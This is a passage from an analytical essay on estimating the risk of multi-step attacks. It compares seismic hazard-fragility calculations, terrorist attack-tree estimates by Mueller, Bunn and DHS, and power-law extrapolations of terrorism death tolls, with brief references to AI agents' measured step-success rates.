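The stopping points would distinguish these cases much better than the average or the fact that no run finished. If every step were equally hard, only 29% of runs would end with 10 to 22 steps completed, and all five runs would do so only about 1 time in 500. If the runs did cluster like that, a hard step near the middle would be the likelier explanation, and the 95% per-step success rate would not predict the agent's chances on the steps after it.

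## Earthquakes and nuclear plants: a power law times a failure curve

METR's data give a step curve but no population of attackers to combine it with. Engineers who assess earthquake risk at nuclear plants have estimates of both a hazard curve and a fragility curve, and have been combining them since the late 1970s. The hazard curve, H(A), gives the yearly frequency of shaking stronger than A at a site, and is close to a power law over a limited range. The fragility curve is a sigmoid that gives the chance that a component, such as a pump or a tank, fails in shaking of strength A.

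### The failure equation

The hazard curve can be written as H(A) = K₁A⁻ᴷ, where K₁ is a constant and the slope K is the tail exponent. Each component has a capacity, the level of shaking at which it fails. The exact capacity is uncertain, so engineers treat it as lognormal, with median C and logarithmic standard deviation β. The fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at shaking level A, is then a cumulative normal curve in the logarithm of A and reaches 50% at A = C.

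If a component's capacity were exactly c, it would fail H(c) times a year. To allow for the spread, we average H over all possible capacities. Let the capacity be C × exp(βZ), where Z follows a standard bell curve. The power law turns H(capacity) into H(C) × exp(−KβZ), and the average of exp(−tZ) is exp(t²/2), so

failure frequency = H(C) × exp(K²β²/2)

Hadjian reaches the same result in *Extension of Seismic Zonation Maps for Design at Any Preselected Failure Probability* by multiplying the two curves and integrating, as Kennedy and Short did in 1994.

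With β = 0.4, the factor exp(K²β²/2) is about 1.4 for K = 2 and 2.1 for K = 3. With β = 0.6 and K = 3, it is about 5. The spread in strength raises the risk because weaker components add more failures than stronger ones prevent. If K = 3, a component half as strong as expected fails eight times as often and one twice as strong fails an eighth as often, so the average failure rate of the two is about four times the expected rate.

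The equation also has a counterpart to the perpetrator distribution. With K = 3 and β = 0.4, about 64% of failures happen in shaking weaker than C. Any one earthquake that weak will probably leave the component working, but such earthquakes are much more common than stronger ones.

### Where the power law comes from

Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, derived the power law from two exponential relationships. The number of earthquakes above magnitude m falls as exp(−rm), with r typically between 1.5 and 2.3. Shaking at a given distance grows exponentially with magnitude, and peak acceleration in southern California grows as exp(0.8m). Combining the two gives a power law with exponent K = r/0.8, or between 1.9 and 2.9. Cornell also averaged over the possible positions of the earthquake along a fault, which changes the constant K₁ but not the exponent.

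So magnitude has a thin, exponential tail and acceleration has a heavy one, though both describe the same earthquakes. The exponent also depends on which measure of shaking the engineer uses. For a site in Turkey where r is 1.48, Cornell's constants give K = 1.85 for peak acceleration, 1.5 for ground velocity and 1.2 for ground displacement. The choice of units was also a problem for capability, but it does no harm here because engineers use the same physical measure in both the power law and the failure curve.

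The derivation puts no upper limit on magnitude, which matters for extreme shaking. At the Turkish site, Cornell's formulas give a peak acceleration of about 0.08 g (8% of the acceleration of gravity) once in 200 years. Extended to once in 100,000 years, the same power law gives 2.3 g. Even at the nearest point of the fault, 45 km away, shaking that strong would require an earthquake of about magnitude 9.7, larger than the largest on record, the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960.

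### How the hazard curve bends

Later hazard curves do steepen at the rare end. Kennedy's *Risk (Performance-Goal) Based Approach for Establishing the SSE Design Response Spectrum* lists typical values for the eastern United States and California. The slopes below are calculated from its values for shaking at 10 cycles a second.

| Yearly frequency of stronger shaking | K, eastern US | K, California |
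|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 4.3 | 6.7 |

An engineer who took the slope from the first row and extended it to the strongest shaking in the list would overstate its frequency about 65 times in the east and 95 times in California. (The bottom rows are themselves the output of models, since nobody has ten million years of records.)

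Extending a steep slope back towards ordinary shaking also overstates the risk. For one Californian component, shaking exceeds the median capacity about 3.5 times in a million years, and K there is 5.3. The next table compares the factor that multiplies H(C) for this component under the straight power law, a curve with a bend, and Kennedy's listed values with interpolation between them.

| Hazard curve | Factor if β = 0.4 | Factor if β = 0.6 |
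|---|---|---|
| Straight power law, K = 5.3 | 9.4 | about 150 |
| Power law with a bend | 3.7 | 8 |
| Kennedy's listed values | 4 | about 10 |

The wider the fragility curve, the more of the calculated risk comes from moderate shaking, where the real hazard curve is much flatter than the straight line.

The bend is a term −q × ln²(A/C) added to the logarithm of H, with q = 1.5 here. The averaging still works and gives exp(K²β²/2v)/√v, where v = 1 + 2qβ². *Derivation of new SAC/FEMA performance evaluation solutions with second-order hazard approximation* (Vamvatsikos, 2013) proposed a correction of this kind because the straight line produces unacceptable errors when the hazard curve bends strongly. *Accurate application and second-order improvement of the SAC/FEMA probabilistic formats* (Vamvatsikos, 2014) ranks the power-law fit as the method's most serious approximation and offers a deliberately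 biased straight line as another remedy.

A straight line can still work well if the engineer chooses the slope carefully. Kennedy took the slope from the tenfold range of frequencies just below the design level, then checked the formula against numerical integration for eight hazard curves and four values of β. The formula was never off by more than about 20%. In Hadjian's example, with β = 0.4, a slope centred on the design level gave a failure probability 13% too high, while a slope taken from slightly rarer shaking gave one 3% too high. Hadjian attributes the smaller error to two errors that happen to offset each other, so the error may be larger in other cases.

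### Estimating the fragility curve

Kennedy uses values of β between 0.30 and 0.45. Analysts usually build β from separate factors of safety, such as those for the soil, the building's response and the strength of the anchor bolts. They give each factor its own log-spread and add the squares. They also separate randomness, which differs from one earthquake to the next, from uncertainty about the median capacity. *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with log-spreads of 0.39 for randomness and 0.30 for uncertainty, which combine to 0.49. With K = 3, randomness alone would multiply the failure frequency by 2, and including the uncertainty raises that factor to 3.

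Whether a larger β means more risk depends on which point of the curve the engineer knows best. If the median is held fixed and K = 3, increasing β from 0.30 to 0.45 raises the failure frequency by two thirds. But plant designers usually fix the level of shaking at which 1% of components fail. The median is then exp(2.326β) times that level, so the same increase in β raises the median and *lowers* the failure frequency by about 40%. Similarly, in attack models, a modeller who is sure of the 50% point and one who is sure of the 1% point should draw opposite conclusions about risk from evidence that the step curve is flatter than they thought.

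Tests constrain the failure curve less than their expense might suggest. Most shake-table tests are qualification tests, according to Budnitz and colleagues. The laboratory shakes an item at or slightly above its design level, and the test ends with the item still working. Suppose a pump passes at 0.3 g and β is 0.4. If its median capacity is 0.9 g, it had a 0.3% chance of failing, and if the median is 1.8 g, it had practically none. The test cannot distinguish these cases, but with K = 3 the risk is eight times as high in the first.

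Past earthquakes help answer broad questions, such as which classes of equipment are rugged. Much of that evidence comes from refineries, factories and conventional power stations, where records of installation and maintenance are often poor. Even among similar vertical pumps, Budnitz and colleagues report failures in shaking that ranged from fairly weak to much stronger. The large Japanese earthquakes of 2007 and 2011 hit several nuclear plants and added mostly examples of equipment that did not fail.

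### Components that fail together

Nuclear plants have spare pumps and generators so that one can fail without disaster, but an earthquake shakes all of them at once. If N identical components fail independently in shaking of a given strength, each with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is pᴺ. This is the same formula as for the attack chain, except that p depends on the strength of the shaking instead of the actor's capability.

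Budnitz and colleagues calculated how much spares help at two sites, for components with a median capacity of 1.27 g and β = 0.4. At the first site, a single component fails 4.3 times in 100 million years, two independent components both fail 1.3 times, three all fail 0.7 times and four all fail 0.5 times. At the second site, the first spare only halves the frequency of failure. In very strong shaking, all the components tend to fail, however many spares there are. At 2.5 g, a single component fails 96% of the time, and three all fail 87% of the time.

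For a power-law hazard, the gain from a second component has a simple form. The frequency with which both fail is the frequency for one, multiplied by

2Φ(−Kβₛ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and βₛ is the part of the log-spread that is separate for each component. If K = 3, β = 0.4 and all of the spread is separate, both fail 40% as often as one. If half the variance is common, because the two pumps share a design or a floor, the figure is 55%. If all of it is common, the second pump is useless.

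In practice, analysts have mostly used the two extremes. They assume that identical components side by side all fail together and that all other components fail independently. This rule comes from Michael Bohn's work in the 1980s, though his original version also had intermediate values. Budnitz and colleagues recommend replacing it, where it matters, with a 1985 method by Reed, McCann and others, which splits the variance into common and separate parts as above. In their example of three identical components side by side, the old rule puts the yearly frequency of joint failure at 4.2 in a million, which is too high compared with 1.15 under the new method and 1.0 under independence. For three different components side by side, the old rule assumes independence and gives 0.36 in a million, which is too low compared with 0.53 under the new method.

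The split itself is the weak point. Budnitz and colleagues hoped that test and earthquake data would settle it, but concluded that they could not. Laboratories have seldom shaken two identical items to failure on the same table. The split therefore rests on judgment, and the experts they consulted did not always agree. In the lower part of the fragility curve for two large water tanks, most experts put the chance that the second tank fails if the first does at 0.1 to 0.3, while one thought it might be 0.5 to 0.7. The effect on a whole plant is often modest. In the ten risk assessments the team reviewed, the treatment of joint failure typically changed the frequency of core damage by 30% to 60%, and always by less than a factor of two.

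### From shaking to actors

| Earthquake risk | Attack model |
|---|---|
| Shaking, A | Capability, x |
| Slope of the hazard curve, K | Tail exponent, a |
| Median capacity, C | Difficulty, d |
| Log-spread, β | About 1.6/k |
| All N spare components fail | The actor passes all N steps |

The conversion between β and k matches the slopes of the cumulative bell curve and the logistic curve at their midpoints. Kennedy's range for β corresponds to a steepness k between 3.5 and 5.3. Claude Opus 4.5's measured steepness of 0.58 on METR's tasks corresponds to a β of about 2.8. Machines bolted to a floor fail within a fairly narrow range of shaking, while agents have a mix of successes and failures across a very wide range of task lengths.

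With curves as flat as that, the seismic formula can predict more successes than attempts. In the earlier example with a = 2, k = 0.5 and a difficulty of 10,000, one actor in 100 million has a capability above the difficulty. The matching β is 3.2, and the factor exp(a²β²/2) is about 700 million. The formula then predicts seven successes per actor in a one-step chain, although each actor tries only once. This happens because the formula extends the power law far below the capability of the weakest actor in the model. The earlier results for logistic curves avoid this error because they keep the minimum capability. Engineers can usually ignore the corresponding lower limit on shaking, because very weak shaking contributes almost nothing to the result when the fragility curve is narrow.

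The treatment of joint failure may be the most useful part for attack modellers to borrow. An informer can threaten every step of a plot, which makes the steps' tolerances vary together, and the 1985 method can represent this. Modellers would have to guess how much of the variation is shared, as engineers do, but with fewer tests to go on.

A plant's strength does not affect where earthquakes happen, but attackers can look for the easiest step, so the fragility curve for a defended target may change once attackers have seen it. Earthquakes also have a much longer record. Cornell's Turkish figures come from a region with 1,953 years of data, and the fitted line implies about 195 earthquakes above magnitude 5 in that time. No such list exists for attempted biological attacks. Even with these records, estimates for rare, large earthquakes can still be disputed. Kennedy lists core damage frequencies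 for US plants based on hazard curves from the Electric Power Research Institute, and notes that curves from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave substantially higher results.

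## Terrorist attack trees: fixed probabilities and adversaries who adapt

Some well-known estimates of terrorism risk give each step of an attack a single probability and leave out differences in capability. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) listed twenty barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome to build a nuclear bomb from stolen material and set it off. They include finding a badly guarded source of material, building the device in secret, and moving and detonating it. A group with a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of overcoming all twenty. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, which Mueller finds somewhat more realistic, the overall chance is about 1 in 3.5 billion.

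Mueller offers these figures as an illustration. He thinks 50% is far too high for nearly all the barriers, so he believes one in a million greatly overstates the terrorists' chances. The next table shows how much the result depends on the two numbers he chose.

| Chance at each barrier | 3 barriers | 10 barriers | 20 barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4% | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
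| 50% | 12.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |

Repeating the whole attempt raises the terrorists' chance of success only in proportion to the number of attempts. If they have a 50% chance of passing each barrier, a hundred attempts give them about a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least one success. Mueller considers a dozen attempts more realistic than a hundred.

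### Bunn's model

Four years earlier, *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) reached a very different answer with far fewer steps. In its numerical example, two groups are capable enough to have some chance of success, and each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year. An attempt follows one of four routes to a weapon or the material for one.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success |
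|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with insiders | 30% | 30% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% |

Weighting each route by its share gives a 20% chance of acquisition. A group that has acquired something then has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance per attempt is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6%. With 0.6 attempts expected per year, the yearly probability is

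1 − (1 − 0.056)⁰·⁶ = 3.4%

which comes to 29% over ten years. Bunn calls this one plausible set of values and invites readers to substitute their own. If he halves both the chance of acquisition and the chance of building a working bomb, the ten-year figure drops to 8%.

One of Bunn's policy examples contains an error. He imagines a counterterrorism effort that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%, and he reports that the ten-year probability falls to 9.4%. The effort would reduce the yearly probability to about 48% of its original value (0.8 × 0.6), so the ten-year figure should be about 15%. Bunn applied the 40% cut to the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% probability per attempt.

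Repeated attempts explain very little of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates. Bunn expects only six attempts in ten years, but he gives each a 5.6% chance of success, about 59,000 times Mueller's figure of roughly one in a million. To have a 5.6% chance of passing twenty barriers, a group would have to pass each one 87% of the time. Part of the difference may be that the two authors have different groups in mind. Bunn counts only groups that are already capable and sophisticated, which in effect excludes the lower part of the capability distribution. He thinks there were no such groups before the late 1980s and one or two when he wrote.

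No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn's article. Bunn's figures implied a 50% chance of this, so it is only weak evidence against his estimate and does little to distinguish it from Mueller's. It is much stronger evidence against the estimate of the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of nineteen years without an explosion would be 1.4%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, called Bunn's calculation plausible and thought Garwin's figure was about ten times too high.

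### The dispute over long chains

Critics of estimates like Mueller's say that anyone can make an event look nearly impossible by dividing it into enough steps. They call this the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst who commits it may forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier steps, hesitate to assign 95% to a step that a competent group would almost certainly pass, or consider only one route.

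Mueller's list is open to all three complaints. At least four of his barriers require helpers to stay loyal and seven require that nobody notice anything, and a group that has gone unnoticed at six of those seven is probably good at keeping secrets. Mueller tried to make the barriers independent but concedes that some may be linked. He suggests, for example, that a group might choose its members for loyalty instead of competence, which would help with secrecy but hurt the technical work. He adds that raising the odds a thousandfold, from one in 3.5 billion, would still leave them at one in 3.5 million. He also argues that two other routes, stealing a finished weapon and being given one by a state, are less likely to work.

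The number of steps should not affect the overall chance of success if the probabilities are right. When an analyst splits a step with a 50% chance into two equal parts, each part should get about 71%. Mueller says he could have presented one of his barriers as three. Giving each of the three a 50% chance would have cut the group's overall chance of success to a quarter of its earlier value, although its task was the same.

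Leaving steps out causes the opposite error. Mueller complains that many writers look at the barriers one at a time, find that each is "not impossible" and conclude that the whole plot is a serious danger. A short list makes this mistake easier, because a single item can cover a lot of work. Bunn's 40% chance of turning material into a bomb covers roughly eight of Mueller's barriers, including assembling a team, doing the work and staying hidden throughout. That implies an 89% chance of getting past each one. At Mueller's 50% per barrier, a group would get through all eight once in 256 attempts.

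Neither Bunn nor Mueller has a frequency to support his figure, and the statements they cite are compatible with both 40% and 4%. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study for the view that a small group could potentially do the work. Mueller quotes Garwin, the physicist who gave such a high overall estimate, as saying that nobody could do it with high confidence.

### What averaging costs

Suppose an attack has six equally hard steps. One percent of actors are capable and pass each step 90% of the time, and the other 99% pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate is

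0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.8%

An analyst who multiplies that average over six steps gets 1.6 successes per million actors. The correct calculation multiplies within each group before averaging:

0.01 × 0.9⁶ + 0.99 × 0.1⁶ = 0.53%

This is over 3,000 times higher. Capable actors commit more than 99.9% of the successful attacks, and the average of 10.8% describes almost nobody.

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities still holds, but the conditional probabilities are not 10.8% after the first step.

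| Step | Capable actors' share of those attempting it | Chance of passing, among those attempting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% |
| 4 | 88% | 80% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 89% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% |

The six unrounded figures in the last column multiply to 0.53%. An expert could therefore get the right answer without any capability distribution, but only by estimating 11% for the first step and 90% for the last, even though the steps are equally hard. An expert who pictures an ordinary plotter at every step will estimate 11% for all six.

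The same effect can outweigh Mueller's thousandfold correction. If the average chance at each of his twenty barriers is one third, but one group in a hundred passes each of them 90% of the time, the average chance of completing the chain is about 0.12%. That is over four million times his one in 3.5 billion. Mueller would deny that any terrorist group is that good, but an average for all groups can't settle a dispute about the best one. In the six-step example, too, the chance of completing every step is almost exactly proportional to the share of capable actors. If that share is 0.1% instead of 1%, the true chance falls to 0.053%, while the average pass rate barely moves, from 10.8% to 10.1%.

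Averaging has the opposite effect on a risk that repeats every year. NDU Press (2018) published a chart showing that a 10% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism, if it persists for 50 years, makes an attack almost certain (99.5%). If the 10% is instead the average of two equally likely possibilities, a yearly chance of 20% and a yearly chance of zero, the probability of an attack within 50 years is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is zero.

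### Second tries

A group that can retry a single step gains much more than one that has to restart the whole chain. At 50% per barrier, a second try raises the chance of passing that barrier to 75%. If the group can retry once at each of Mueller's twenty barriers, its chance of completing the chain rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 315. If it can retry at only half of them, the chance is 1 in 18,000. Running the whole chain twice only doubles the original chance.

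These gains depend on the group having failed through bad luck. If it failed because no member has the necessary skill, it will probably fail again, just as AI agents tended to fail every attempt at some of METR's tasks. Many failures also end the plot, since an arrested plotter rarely gets another chance. Mueller argues that failed attempts also help defenders by revealing weaknesses that governments can then fix.

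The first official US assessment of bioterrorism risk used a wrong formula for repeated attacks. If one attack has succeeded and each further one succeeds with probability λ until the authorities stop the campaign, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. For the same λ, the Department of Homeland Security's original formula gives 1.25 and its replacement gives 91. The reviewers who caught both errors also doubted the correct formula's assumption that λ stays constant, because the United States would change its defences after the first attack, as it did after September 11, 2001.

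### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats. According to an interim report by the National Academies, the Department of Homeland Security completed its first on January 31, 2006. The Academies' research council then reviewed the method, and its committee set out its technical findings in 2008 in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*.

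The Department borrowed the event tree from reactor safety and used it to rank 28 biological agents. Its tree has 17 stages, beginning with how often terrorists start an attack and which target and agent they pick. Later stages cover acquisition, production, transport and release. Five of the 17 are opportunities for the authorities to detect or stop the attack, and the rest depend on the terrorists. Experts, mostly from the contractor Battelle, estimated the probability of each branch. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities for each agent and combined them with estimates of deaths. A typical scenario had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion, but the tree adds up many thousands of scenarios, so it avoids the mistake of following only one route.

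The Department then divided every agent's risk by the total for all 28, so that the average risks summed to 1, and did not publish the total. The National Academies committee thought this made the results nearly useless for deciding what to do. If better detectors and quarantine cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published numbers would change. The numbers can also mislead when only one risk changes. Suppose three agents have expected deaths of 60, 30 and 10, and a vaccine halves the deaths from the first. The normalised risks go from 60%, 30% and 10% to 43%, 43% and 14%, so the other two agents appear to have become more dangerous.

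Another recommendation was to ask experts for a single probability at each branch instead of a range, because only the average of the range affects the result. This is correct for a single event, but along a chain it holds only if the uncertainties at different steps are unrelated, or if the experts give each probability on the assumption that the attacker passed all the earlier steps. Otherwise it repeats the averaging error. In the six-step example, an expert who thinks there is a 1% chance that the attackers are capable would report 10.8% for every step, and the simplified tree would give an overall probability of success of 1.6 in a million.

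The committee's main objection was to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. Experts had to estimate in advance how likely terrorists were to choose each agent, and the three agents they thought most likely together received 80% of the probability. Those probabilities were then fixed, so they would not change if scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, or if the government stockpiled a perfect treatment for it. The National Academies concluded that the analysis should produce such probabilities instead of taking them as inputs.

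The Department of Homeland Security (2008) disputed a key recommendation of the review in a letter to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, enclosing a poll of risk and decision analysts and a survey of earlier work on intelligent adversaries. After the review came out, the Department promised in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the review's "credible, substantiated" recommendations.

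The Department could reasonably assign probabilities to an attacker's deliberate choices, because a probability can express the defender's ignorance without implying that the attacker acts at random. A chess player can likewise give sensible odds on an opponent's next move without knowing the opponent's plan. But the probabilities should change as the situation changes, and in the 2006 tree they were fixed. This flaw matters less for estimating current risk than for deciding which defence to buy.

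### Attackers who choose

In a decision tree, the attacker picks the best option at each of their branches and chance determines the rest. The analyst finds the best options by working backwards from the final outcomes. A game model adds the defender's choices. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, divides a limited defence budget to minimise the greatest risk an attacker could then create. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* argues that event trees are not enough on their own and recommends models of this kind.

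The table shows how much the choice of route can affect Bunn's ten-year probability, recalculated as defenders make theft with insiders harder. In the middle column, the groups choose routes in his original proportions, and in the last they always choose the route most likely to succeed.

| Chance that theft with insiders succeeds | Fixed shares | Best route every time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 41% |
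| 15% | 23% | 29% |
| 7.5% | 20% | 29% |

The first improvement helps even more against groups that choose their route, but the next has no effect because they have already switched to another one. Defensive priorities also change. With insider theft still at 30%, completely closing the black market cuts the fixed-share figure from 29% to 21% but leaves the figure for groups that choose at 41%, because a group that always takes the best route would not have used the black market anyway.

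These models assume that the attacker knows roughly how likely each route is to succeed, and that the analyst knows what the attacker wants. Suppose one attack has a 30% chance of killing 100 people and another has a 10% chance of killing 1,000. A group that wants to maximise expected deaths would choose the second, while a group that cares most about avoiding failure would choose the first. A model that assumes the attacker will make the most harmful choice tends to overstate the risk, and the National Academies accept that their approach gives a conservative estimate.

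Some evidence suggests that real terrorists do not choose so well. Bunn found no confirmed case of outsiders attacking a nuclear site with the clear aim of stealing weapons or material, although some sites had very weak security, and he calls this something of a puzzle. The groups may not have known which sites were weak, may have feared the response, or may not have been ready to use what they stole. A model with perfectly informed attackers would have predicted an attack on those sites, if any group had wanted one.

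Most of these calculations also assume that every attacker has the same options and the same chance of success with each. Suppose one route has a single step of difficulty 100, another has five steps of difficulty 10, and all the step curves have a steepness of 1. An actor with a capability of 10 succeeds 9% of the time on the short route and 3% on the long one. An actor with a capability of 100 succeeds 50% and 62% of the time, respectively. The weaker actor should therefore choose the short route and the stronger actor the long one, so closing the short route would mainly stop weak actors. A model that uses a single probability for the attacker's choice of route can't show this difference.

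Capability may also respond to defences. Bunn sketches the security of nuclear sites and the capability of terrorist groups on the same scale, where outsiders can steal material only if the two distributions overlap. Better security at the weakest sites removes most of the overlap. But he warns that groups may react by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and that nobody knows how much capability they could gain. Groups may also give up. In another of his examples, better security makes theft and black-market purchases less likely to succeed, which reduces attempts by a fifth. The ten-year probability falls from 29% to 14%. Without the drop in attempts, it would be 17%.

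### Evidence for the inputs

Modelling attackers' choices more realistically does not make up for the lack of data. The National Academies' *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* notes that analysts can draw curves of likely losses much more easily for natural disasters than for bioterrorism. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes the same shortage of data for nuclear risks. It cites a database of terrorist attacks that includes 13 radiological incidents. One man carried out ten of them by posting envelopes to Japanese government offices over three days, so at most four actors account for all 13.

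The 2023 report recommends that analysts model the links between events and state their assumptions. It discusses war games and red teams (people who play the attacker) as ways to find attack routes the analysts missed. But a war game does not directly provide an estimate of how likely a route is, and it typically follows only one of many possible sequences of choices.

Most of the numbers therefore have to come from expert judgment. The National Academies recommend asking experts only about subjects they have experience with, and telling decision makers how the experts were chosen. In an attack chain, the experts would have to judge how a group that had already passed five steps would do at the sixth, and hardly anyone has observed such a group.

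## Death tolls of terrorist attacks: extrapolating the tail

An analyst can fit a curve to the death tolls of thousands of past attacks and extend it to attacks larger than any on record, instead of estimating a probability for each step of an attack.

The answer then depends mainly on the tail exponent a, which in this section describes deaths per attack instead of capability. With a = 1.4, attacks with ten times as many deaths are 25 times as rare, so each tenfold range of death tolls accounts for fewer deaths than the range below it. With a = 0.5, they are only about three times as rare, so each range accounts for about three times as many deaths as the one below, and one attack can kill more people than all earlier attacks combined.

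If deaths rise as capability to the power *b*, a power law in capability with exponent *a* gives a power law in death tolls with exponent *a*/*b*. Nobody has measured *b*, so a heavy tail in death tolls is not evidence of a heavy tail in capability.

### Attacks since 1968

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and June 2006. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so September 11, 2001 appears as three attacks. The one in New York, with 2,749 deaths, is by far the deadliest in the database. The 9,101 attacks that killed someone caused 4.35 deaths on average, and the New York attack accounts for 7% of all deaths. The 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths fit a power law with a = 1.38 (standard error 0.06).

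Models without a heavy tail do badly on these data. Clauset and colleagues took a standard regression that uses factors such as democracy and income to predict how often countries suffer terrorism, and applied it to deaths. Its highest prediction for any attack was fewer than 10 deaths.

The exponent depends on what the database includes. It was about 1 until 1998 and about 1.5 afterwards, when the compilers began including many more domestic attacks. For an attack 100 times as deadly as the cut-off, that difference changes the estimated frequency by a factor of ten.

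*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* explains why we might be able to learn about rare, large attacks from common, small ones. Seismologists can do this with earthquakes because the same physical process produces both small and large ones. It is much less clear whether the same process produces both small and large terrorist attacks.

### An attack as large as September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the New York attack was, given all the others. They used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack before fitting any model. The deadliest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

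A simple version of their calculation needs only a few numbers. There were 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. If a = 1.4, the share of these with at least 2,749 deaths is

(2,749/10)⁻¹·⁴ = 0.000385

or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the 994 was that large is 1 − (1 − 0.000385)⁹⁹⁴, or 32%. Starting the power law at one death instead of ten gives only 18%, because that curve predicts too few attacks with ten or more deaths (4% instead of the actual 7.5%).

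To allow for uncertainty in the exponent, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap. They built an artificial record by drawing attacks at random from the real list with replacement, so some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They then fitted a curve to this record and calculated the chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths. They repeated this 10,000 times, using the average chance as their estimate and the spread to set its interval. They did this for a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential. In a stretched exponential, the share of attacks with more than x deaths falls as exp(−λxᵝ) with β below 1, which is slower than in an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than in any power law.

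| Curve | Chance of at least one attack this large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, cut-off estimated afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential above 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal above 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and colleagues rejected the lognormal in 2007, but the later comparison of likelihoods could not distinguish between these curves. Under all of them, the chance is far above 1%, the level below which Clauset and Woodard would call an event statistically unlikely. They conclude that the attack was not an outlier.

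That conclusion depends less on the choice of data and method than the percentages do. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gives 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Fitting each type of weapon separately gives 56%. For attacks in developed countries, the estimate is 3% when the fitting procedure sets the cut-off and 22.5% when the cut-off is fixed at 10 deaths.

The curves also stay close together because the extrapolation is short. An attack with 2,749 deaths is only five or six times as deadly as the largest one in the fitted data, and at that size the power law's probability is three times the lognormal's. But the gap grows at higher death tolls. Compared with a lognormal that has a third of the power law's probability at 2,749 deaths and the same median above ten deaths, the power law's probability is about 170 times as high at a million deaths and several million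 times as high at 5 billion.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one such attack between 2012 and 2021, under three assumptions about how many deadly attacks would occur each year.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (about the level of 1998–2002) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (about the level of 2007) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
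| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The number of attacks matters at least as much as the curve, and it is very hard to predict. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks with at least ten deaths stayed near 8%, which gives some support for assuming that severity is stable.

One decade of data is weak evidence about which curve is right. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of no such attack in ten years is 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so a decade without one would favour the lognormal by only 1.5 to 1.

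*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a comment on the article, objects to predicting rare events from history alone. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) point out that the worldwide distribution of death tolls is remarkably smooth, although each attack depends on many chance circumstances. They take this smoothness as a sign that common attacks carry information about rare ones, but they also call it a puzzle. Without an explanation for the pattern, it is hard to know how far it extends.

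### From thousands of deaths to billions

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended a power law to attacks that kill most of humanity. For chemical and biological attacks, they assumed a tail exponent of 0.5, starting from one death. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

(5 × 10⁹)⁻⁰·⁵ = 0.000014

or 1.4 in 100,000. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that such an attack leads to extinction, for example because society breaks down. This gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare, with an exponent of 0.41 from the death tolls of 97 wars, gives 5 in 10 million.

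Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 divides the chance of more than 5 billion deaths by (5 × 10⁹)⁰·², or 87, and the yearly extinction risk falls to about 1.6 in 100 million. The paper's purpose was to compare the cost-effectiveness of different kinds of biosecurity spending. In the terrorism model, the higher exponent would raise the cost of reducing extinction risk from about $18 to nearly $1,600 per year of life saved.

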